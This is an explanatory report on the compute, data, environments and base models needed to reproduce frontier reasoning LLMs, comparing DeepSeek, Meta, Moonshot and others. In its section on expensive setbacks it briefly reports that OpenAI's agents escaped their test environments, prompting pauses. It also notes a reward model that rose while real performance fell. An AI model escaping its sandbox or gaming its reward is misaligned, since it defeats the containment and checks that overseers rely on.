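| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training took about 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Added training took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining |
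| 2025 | OpenAI o3 | More than 10 times o1's reinforcement learning compute |
| 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 H800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning |
| 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | An increase over Grok 3 similar to that from o1 to o3 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training budget above 10% of pretraining cost |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the comparisons for o3 and Grok 4, citing OpenAI and xAI. Converting such ratios into dollars requires a starting figure, which OpenAI has not published for o1. The sums could still be very large. If o1's reinforcement learning had used 5.5% as much compute as its pretraining, as R1's did in GPU-hours, a tenfold increase on the same base model would have raised the cost of that stage to more than half the cost of pretraining.

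*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained its M1 model with three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s, at a cost of $530,000. This run used about 1.8 times R1's added GPU-hours and followed further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek roughly doubled the share of its spending that went to post-training between R1 and V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the new post-training budget at 10% or more of "pretraining cost". If that cost was close to V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000, which is still a small sum for any company that can afford the base model. With it, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's GPT-5, released four months earlier, on several reasoning tests. On AIME 2025, V3.2 scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 94.6%. The gap was wider on MCP-Mark, a test of software tool use, where V3.2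 scored 38.0% and GPT-5 scored 50.9%.

DeepSeek reported steady improvement as it extended reinforcement learning and expected further gains from a larger budget. It also judged that the gap between closed and open models was widening and named low spending on post-training as one of three causes. By contrast, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI argued in July 2026 that open developers had advanced quickly in reinforcement learning and inference-time compute but had hardly increased the scale of pretraining. The company's release page for Kimi K3, Kimi (2026), presents K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

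Each company said the main weakness was something its own new model had just improved, so neither is impartial. Both claims may also have been right when they were published. If open developers raised their post-training budgets after V3.2, the size of the base model would probably become the larger obstacle.

### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran the most systematic of these studies. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000 hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and measured how often the model solved those as training went on. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

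R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A (not the advantage in GRPO) is the ceiling that the share approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The values in this example are invented but plausible: a start of 0.30, a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 2. The model solves 45% of the problems after 10,000 hours, 54% after 20,000, 58% after 40,000 and just under 60% after 80,000. The last 40,000 hours add just over one percentage point.

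On a curve like this, a follower with half the leader's budget can perform almost as well. But the curve holds only for a fixed model and set of problems, and a developer can move to a higher curve. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling. Some of the flattening comes from the test rather than the model, because the share of problems solved cannot exceed 100%.

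In one of the study's comparisons, calculating the last layer of the network at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Most other popular adjustments changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For instance, dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO made little difference, and DeepSeek left the division out for V3.2. Some recipes that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a developer that tests only on a small scale may choose the wrong recipe.

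Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. Other developers can now use the recipe and the curve without repeating the whole study. In this respect, publication has made reasoning post-training cheaper to copy, although leading developers have also scaled it up.

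DeepSeek has also disclosed how it made reinforcement learning more stable for mixture-of-experts models. Training was unstable because the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model could send the same token to different experts. DeepSeek fixed this by recording which experts were used during generation and using the same ones in training. It calls this crucial and has done it since a model dated March 2025, nine months before the V3.2 report.

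### Training environments and graders

DeepSeek's September report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and training environments, and introduces no new post-training algorithm. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task, such as a computer with a faulty program and a set of tests. A grader is whatever determines whether the attempt succeeded.

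The new Chinese models have also converged on much the same training sequence. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in June, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different domains with GRPO, using settings close to its earlier ones. It then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. The third-party research notes *Kimi K3* describe a similar sequence at Moonshot, with nine specialists divided by domain and by how long they reason. A rival could read about either company's method, but the tasks and graders are harder to get.

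DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on problems with short, definite answers, and even these took work to prepare. It collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that do not publish their test cases. It had an earlier model write programs to generate tests, discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and kept those that exposed known wrong solutions. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software projects because each evaluation took so long, and says this is why R1 improved little on V3 at such work. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines, although DeepSeek thought suitable training environments would not be hard to build.

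Within a year it had built them in large numbers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek searched millions of reported bugs and their fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An AI agent installed each program and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing else.

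For the general tasks, an agent collected data on a subject, wrote tools for using the data, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a program to check it. It then made the task harder step by step, revising the solution and checking program to match. One example is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under budget rules that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, since the rest are useless for training with GRPO. This left 1,827 environments. In a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 solved 12% and the best closed model 62%.

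Other developers have moved in the same direction. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) highlights a large pipeline for generating such tasks, along with reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the company trained K3 a year later in 51 million sandboxes, which are small simulated computers where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. That number indicates the rough scale of the training but can't be converted into GPU-hours. Sandboxes also add a cost that R1's mathematics problems did not have, since each attempt needs a working computer as well as an AI chip, and the chip may have to wait for a slow program to finish.

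Moonshot has released its sandbox software, but a rival still has to fill the sandboxes with tasks and graders. A developer can hide these more easily than it can hide that a method exists. Customers see what a model can do, but not which tasks it practised on or how a program scored them. The published weights of an open model do not contain the tasks either. DeepSeek's description lets others build a similar collection, and because agents do most of the work, a company with a capable model needs fewer people. It must still run the pipeline, pay for the failed attempts and find the faulty graders.

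A bad grader can make a model worse. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces fell. Programs that check answers are less prone to this, but nobody has a program that can reliably grade an essay or legal advice. For general requests like these, DeepSeek trained V3.2 using a language model that graded each answer against criteria specific to the prompt, so the grading depended on how good a model DeepSeek already had.

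## Published accounts of large pretraining runs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes almost two months of pretraining on 2,048 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on eight times as many. DeepSeek's two main training runs for R1, which came after V3's pretraining, took less than 12 days on 512 chips. A rival can learn much of the pretraining method from the two papers, but it still needs the chips, the data and people who can keep a large pretraining run going.

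### The two runs in numbers

The compute for each run is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. V3 is a mixture of experts, so N counts only the parameters active for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, so N is its full parameter count.

V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

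| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | Up to 16,384 H100s |
| Useful operations per chip per second | About 340 trillion | About 400 trillion |
| Chip-hours of pretraining | 2.7 million | About 26 million |

Dividing Llama's training compute by the per-chip speed Meta measured gives the chip-hours. At that speed, 16,384 chips would need about 67 days if nothing broke.

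### What a run of this size requires

The chips have to work as one machine. Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta had to spread the model over many chips. The eight chips in a server shared the arithmetic of each layer, 16 servers held successive groups of layers, and 128 such sets of servers processed different text (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips). After every 16 million tokens, all the sets had to combine the weight updates they had computed before any of them could continue. On these figures, this happened about every six seconds, roughly a million times in total.

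This is why developers want the chips close together on a very fast network. Meta's cluster held 24,000 chips in one building, in eight groups of 3,072, with full-speed connections inside each group and much less capacity between groups. Engineers put the chips that exchanged the most data in the same server, and they rewrote parts of Nvidia's communication software, which had been slow on a network this large. A company with the same number of chips spread over several sites could not use Meta's training setup without changing it.

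At 700 watts each, Meta's 16,384 chips drew about 11.5 megawatts, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling. That was already small by the standards of the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 200 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 600 a year later, although it used this for research and serving customers as well as training.

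With so many parts, failures are frequent. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of the run, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, faults in the chips' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. In six cases a chip returned wrong numbers without reporting an error, which can spoil a model if nobody notices.

One failed chip can stop the whole job, so developers regularly save the state of the run and restart from the last saved copy. If a developer saves once an hour, each fault destroys half an hour of work on average. With a fault every three hours, the run loses a sixth of its time, not counting repairs. Saving more often reduces this loss, but all the chips write their data at the same moment and sit idle while the storage system handles it. Meta used 7,500 storage servers for this and kept the run productive more than 90%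 of the time.

Preparing the training text is a separate engineering task. Meta removed repeated web pages, near-identical documents, and any line that occurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It used its previous model, Llama 2, to rate the quality of a sample of pages, then trained a small model to predict those ratings for the rest. Other filters searched for mathematics and code. The final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement mainly to better data and larger scale, since the architecture barely changed from Llama 2.

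### Predicting a large run from small ones

Nobody can afford to try a run of this size several times with different settings. Meta therefore trained many models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and looked for the size that gave the lowest loss at each budget. The largest of these experiments used about 1/3,800 of the compute of the final run. Meta then fitted a curve to the best number of training tokens at each budget:

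D = A × C^α

Meta modeled the optimal number of training tokens, D, as D = A·C^α, where C is the compute in FLOP, and its fit gave A = 0.29 and α = 0.53. Meta concluded from this that 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be best spent training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, and it built a model very close to that.

Extrapolating this far makes the result sensitive to small errors in the exponent, α. With the constants as Meta printed them, the formula gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens, and α would have to be about 0.538 to give 16.55 trillion. Meta also found that the exact choice of model size matters less as compute budgets grow, because models somewhat larger or smaller than the best size do almost as well.

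Low loss is also only an indirect sign that a model will be useful. To forecast a benchmark score, Meta first predicted how much probability the large model would assign to the correct answers, then used smaller models and Llama 2 to convert that probability into a score. The forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly too low.

Other small experiments can mislead. When Meta ended an 8-billion-parameter model's training with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, its scores on them rose by 24.0% and 6.4%. Doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model, which was already good at such problems, barely changed its scores. A developer that has never trained a large model has to find out which of its small-scale results will carry over, or hire someone who knows.

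### How V3 managed with a tenth of the compute

V3 used less than 9% of Llama 3.1 405B's compute and scored about as well. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, V3 scored 88.5% and Llama 88.6%. V3 scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version (75.9% to 73.3%), and on graduate-level science questions (59.1% to 51.1%). The test settings may have differed. DeepSeek had also fine-tuned V3 on reasoning learned from an R1-series model, which probably helped with the science questions. But DeepSeek also judged V3's base version the strongest open base model at the time, so post-training is unlikely to fully explain the results.

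Nearly all of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama has 10.9 times as many active parameters as V3, and the two models were trained on almost the same amount of text. As the table shows, DeepSeek's chips did slightly fewer useful operations per second than Meta's, even though DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which should in theory double the speed.

Most of V3's layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and one shared block. A small component called a router picks eight of the 256 experts for each token, so the model can store what it learns in 671 billion weights while using only 5.5% of them at a time. Meta knew of this design but decided against it to make training as stable as possible, and used more compute as a result.

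The design is hard to train because a router may keep choosing the same few experts and leave the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

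Communication was the larger obstacle. The experts sit on different chips, so the data for each token must travel to eight of them and back in almost every layer. In an analysis of R1 from early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sending the data out to the experts could alone have taken more than 11 days over the links between DeepSeek's servers. With the return trips and the second pass that adjusts the weights, communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers, used the faster links inside each server, and wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating. Even so, the chips achieved only about 23% of their theoretical peak. Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had cost so much, given the design, and concluded that mixtures of experts are difficult to train.

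DeepSeek also found that the H800 lost precision when adding up long series of 8-bit numbers, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it regularly moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. It tried this method on two smaller models, for about a trillion tokens each, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from ordinary training. It had already used two of V3's main architectural features in V2, released earlier in 2024. V3's training never went so wrong that DeepSeek had to go back to an earlier saved copy, probably partly because the company had tried these methods beforehand.

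Like the 405B model, the older Llama 3 70B used compute less efficiently than V3. Epoch AI calculates that it took around twice V3's compute and did considerably worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage to better algorithms and suspects that better data also helped.

Compute requirements therefore depend on the date and the training method. At the end of 2024, a company that wanted a model like Llama 3.1 405B needed about a tenth of the compute Meta had used, provided it could train a mixture-of-experts model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a more extreme example. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, performed comparably on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits only careful data selection, which seems too strong, since the Allen Institute also gave its Olmo models reasoning post-training.

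Falling compute requirements alone do not let a follower catch up with the leader, because a leader with ten times the compute can use the same methods to train a better model. In early 2025 Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American leaders in software efficiency, so the leaders may already have had methods as good as V3's.

### Expensive runs that disappointed

Meta had plenty of money and chips when it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, and by then it had switched to mixture-of-experts models. It previewed Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, almost eight times as many as DeepSeek-V3. A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Outsiders don't know whether pretraining or the later stages were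 at fault.

OpenAI successfully trained GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, but withdrew it from its API in July because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks. A rival that had set out to copy GPT-4.5 would have spent heavily on a model that OpenAI was about to replace with a cheaper one.

OpenAI has had setbacks in 2026 too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months. Only the failed runs are evidence that large-scale training is difficult. The pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, and OpenAI cancelled the release over safety concerns.

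Developers rarely publish a full account of a run that went wrong, so the V3 and Llama reports are too favourable a guide to what a follower should expect. A company planning its own run must allow for a mediocre result, a risk that a thief avoids by taking finished weights.

### The scale of runs in 2026

By 2026, Llama 3.1's training run was no longer large. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Meta's 16,384 chips are about a thousandth of that.

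The leading closed developers seldom disclose the compute behind their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes American data centres that are approaching a gigawatt or more and contain hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A developer that ran 100,000 H100s for 100 days, at the speed per chip Meta achieved, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, nine times Llama 3.1's compute and about 105 times V3's. The cluster DeepSeek used for V3 would need almost 16 years to do the same work. With 500,000 chips the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, and newer chips would raise it further. These figures are estimates of what the data centres could do, and a developer may well use much of that capacity for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead.

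Open developers disclose more, and many of their runs are far smaller. In a table of estimates in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, the largest open model by parameter count is Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters. Only 13 billion of these are active, and training on 17 trillion tokens took an estimated 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% of V3's compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has a fiftieth as many parameters but took more compute, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

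A model's total parameter count is thus a poor guide to how much compute its pretraining took. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, K3 would need about 1.6 trillion active parameters, more than half of its total, to reach the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that 100,000 H100s could perform in 100 days. V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token and Trinity Large about 3%, so K3's pretraining probably took much less compute than such a 100-day run.

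### Who has the compute

American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap vary with what they compare. Parrack puts the national ratio at about 9 to 1. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. That estimate counts chips by location, but Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

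Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top five American developers average about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones at the end of 2026.

Parrack's two ratios are compatible if American compute is spread more widely than China's. For a national ratio of 9 to 1 to become 3.5 to 1 between the leading laboratories, the American laboratory's share of its country's compute must be about 40% of the Chinese laboratory's share of China's. The US has several frontier developers, and much of its compute belongs to none of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the global total for AI at the end of 2025. Smaller developers, companies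 running open-weight models, and systems for images, biology or recommendations probably used much of the rest.

The Institute for Progress figure can also be right if one Chinese company is well ahead of the others. For example, if five American developers had 35 units of compute each, a Chinese leader had 10, and four other Chinese developers had just under 2 each, the leaders would differ by 3.5 to 1 and the averages, 35 and 3.5, by 10 to 1. These numbers are only illustrative, and the two organisations may also count chips differently. The ratio between individual companies is more useful for predicting how soon the best-placed Chinese company could repeat a particular run, while the ratio of averages is better for judging how many companies could try.

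Spending points to a gap of similar size between individual companies. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies also cannot buy as many chips as their budgets would allow, because the US government restricts Nvidia's exports. Chinese hardware is improving, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

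A smaller budget slows research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments that depend on one another cannot all run at once. Knowledge also reaches companies that could not have paid to discover it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, researchers changing jobs, and reconstructing methods from public information as ways this happens.

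Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US could not. An American laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as the leading Chinese laboratory would still have fewer than China as a whole if the Chinese laboratory held less than about 29% of its country's compute. The Chinese government could then in principle support a training run as large as any the American laboratory could attempt. It would first have to bring together chips now in different companies' data centres, or find a way to train one model across them.

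## Experiments on what the base model contributes

Experiments since January 2025 mostly support the view that reasoning post-training mostly brings out ability the base model gained in pretraining, although longer post-training seems to add some new ability. Once DeepSeek had published R1's training method, other developers could apply it to different base models. The more the ability comes from pretraining, the worse the same method should do on a weaker base.

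### The 2025 reproductions of R1

Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out to rebuild R1 in three steps: copy the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and then take a base model through the full training sequence. By 26 May 2025 the project had announced completing only the first step. It had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on 350,000 solutions generated by R1. The recipe was designed for a single server with eight H100s. Because this step needed R1's outputs, it was distillation and not an independent rebuild.

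In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model on 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, and rewarded only correct answers. The trained model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, just above the 47.0% that DeepSeek had reported for its own reinforcement learning on the same base. They used a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each step was large, with 64 answers to each of 128 questions. The 1,200 steps produced about 9.8 million answers, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used for the full-size R1-Zero.

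Luo, Tan and colleagues got the best score for the money with DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview. Training took 3,800 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips (A100-hours) and cost about $4,500. However, they started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and that starting model scored 28.8%. They estimate that running R1's procedure directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for a model this small.

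*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the least data, about 8,000 problems, but trained ten base models on it. The table includes the best of the ten.

| Model | Starting point | Training data | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 solutions from R1 | 52.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | 129,000 problems | 48.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen 1.5B distilled from R1 | 40,000 problems | 43.1 |
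| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | 8,000 problems | 27.2 |

All four fell far short of R1, which scored 79.8%. They also started from far smaller models than V3's base, which has 671 billion parameters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 models that other teams trained with reinforcement learning after R1's release. None has more than 32 billion parameters, and at least 13 started from a Qwen model or from a Qwen model distilled from R1. Hugging Face reports, however, that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions to programming contests beat R1 on one narrow test, problems from the 2024 informatics olympiad.

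### One recipe on many base models

Hu and colleagues applied the same recipe to four sizes of Qwen2.5. Scores on AIME 2024 rose from 1.0% with 0.5 billion parameters to 3.5% with 1.5 billion, 17.9% with 7 billion and 48.1% with 32 billion. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained from V3's base model with different data and settings, reached 77.9%. A developer that had the recipe but only a 7-billion-parameter base model would have fallen far short of R1.

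Zeng and colleagues varied the model family as well as the size. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for seven of their ten models.

| Base model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
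| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

Training improved every base model but mostly preserved their ranking. Llama-3.1-8B's average score doubled, but the share of AIME problems it solved stayed at 0.2%. Mistral-7B's answers grew longer, but many were incoherent and mixed languages. Zeng and colleagues also found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model, as one would expect from GRPO, which learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong.

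Reasoning training improved general knowledge much less than it improved reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 84.9% on MMLU, compared with 83.3% for its base model. On MMLU-Pro, which requires more reasoning, it scored 74.4%, compared with 55.1% for the base model. The small MMLU gain is consistent with R1's small gain in factual recall over V3.

### Testing with many attempts

These scores measure how often a model is right on a single attempt. They do not distinguish a model that can never solve a problem from one that solves it once in a hundred attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of success on each attempt at a problem, then for that problem:

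pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers do not know p, so they generate n answers, count the number that are correct, c, and work out the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

In a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 50% chance on six of the problems and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the base model scores 5% and the trained model 30%. At k = 18, both score about 60%. At k = 100, the base model scores over 99%, while the trained model remains at 60%. The trained model is much better for someone who asks only once, even though the base model can solve more of the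 problems with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The same crossover appeared in larger Qwen models, in Llama-3.1-8B, and in tests of programming and visual reasoning. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

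A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the 25 hardest problems the base model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

The evidence that training adds few new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it destroys old ones. After 150 steps, the trained model was less than a point behind the base at pass@256, and on MATH-500 it was a point ahead. By step 450 it had fallen further behind, but at 128 problems a step it had also seen each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. It then scored 42.5% on the training problems and 28.3% on new ones, though the two scores had been almost equal at step 150. Some of the later loss may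 therefore come from overtraining on a small set.

The choice of algorithm mattered less than the base model. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, and the models trained with them had pass@1 scores of 23.8% to 28.1% on the 821 problems. A rival that did not know which algorithm a leader had used would be at little disadvantage at this scale, although Khatri and colleagues found that some technical choices matter more in long training runs.

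*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines individual problems that a model appeared to learn to solve through training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training helped mostly by improving formatting, while sustained training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

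A base model with a high pass@256 is still not a substitute for a reasoning model. If it is right once in 256 attempts, someone has to pick out the correct answer, which is practical only where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning moves that checking into training, so customers don't have to do it themselves.

### Reasoning habits learned before post-training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why two base models of the same size respond so differently to the same training. They used the code of TinyZero, another early reproduction, to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown requires little knowledge, so differences in the models' knowledge should matter less than in most tests. Both models started with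 similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work, abandoned failing approaches, split problems into parts and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed them. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well. Placeholder text of the same length did not help, so the benefit didn't come simply from writing more.

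They also tried a more general treatment, continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that a larger Qwen model had rewritten as worked problems showing the habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. A second version of Llama, trained on similar text without the habits, improved little.

Supplying what the base model lacked thus took far less text than the trillions of tokens in a full pretraining run. But Gandhi and colleagues tested the result on one puzzle, and stronger models had written or rewritten the text, so this was partly distillation. Their results may also overstate how often a base model must already check its work or backtrack for reinforcement learning to help. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B almost never did either before training, but did so in about half its answers afterwards. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare habit, provided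 the habit sometimes leads to a correct answer.

*OctoThinker* (2025) addresses the same weakness in Llama on a larger scale. During reinforcement learning, Llama tended to give its final answer too early and to repeat itself. Mid-training on text rich in reasoning made it much more suitable for reinforcement learning, and more mid-training brought further gains. The first stage alone used 200 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Many companies that could not afford to pretrain a frontier model could afford that. The strength of a base model therefore depends partly on the data chosen for late in training. It remains unclear how far such data can make up for a model's smaller size, because Qwen2.5's smallest versions did poorly under Hu and colleagues' recipe even though the family already had useful reasoning habits.

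### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to whether the answer is right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute, improved little or got worse under random rewards. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

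Since a random reward contains no information about mathematics, the gain must come from something already in Qwen. One explanation is that Qwen had memorised some of the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes Qwen more likely to retrieve stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that the official chat format lowers the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain comes from the model getting used to that format.

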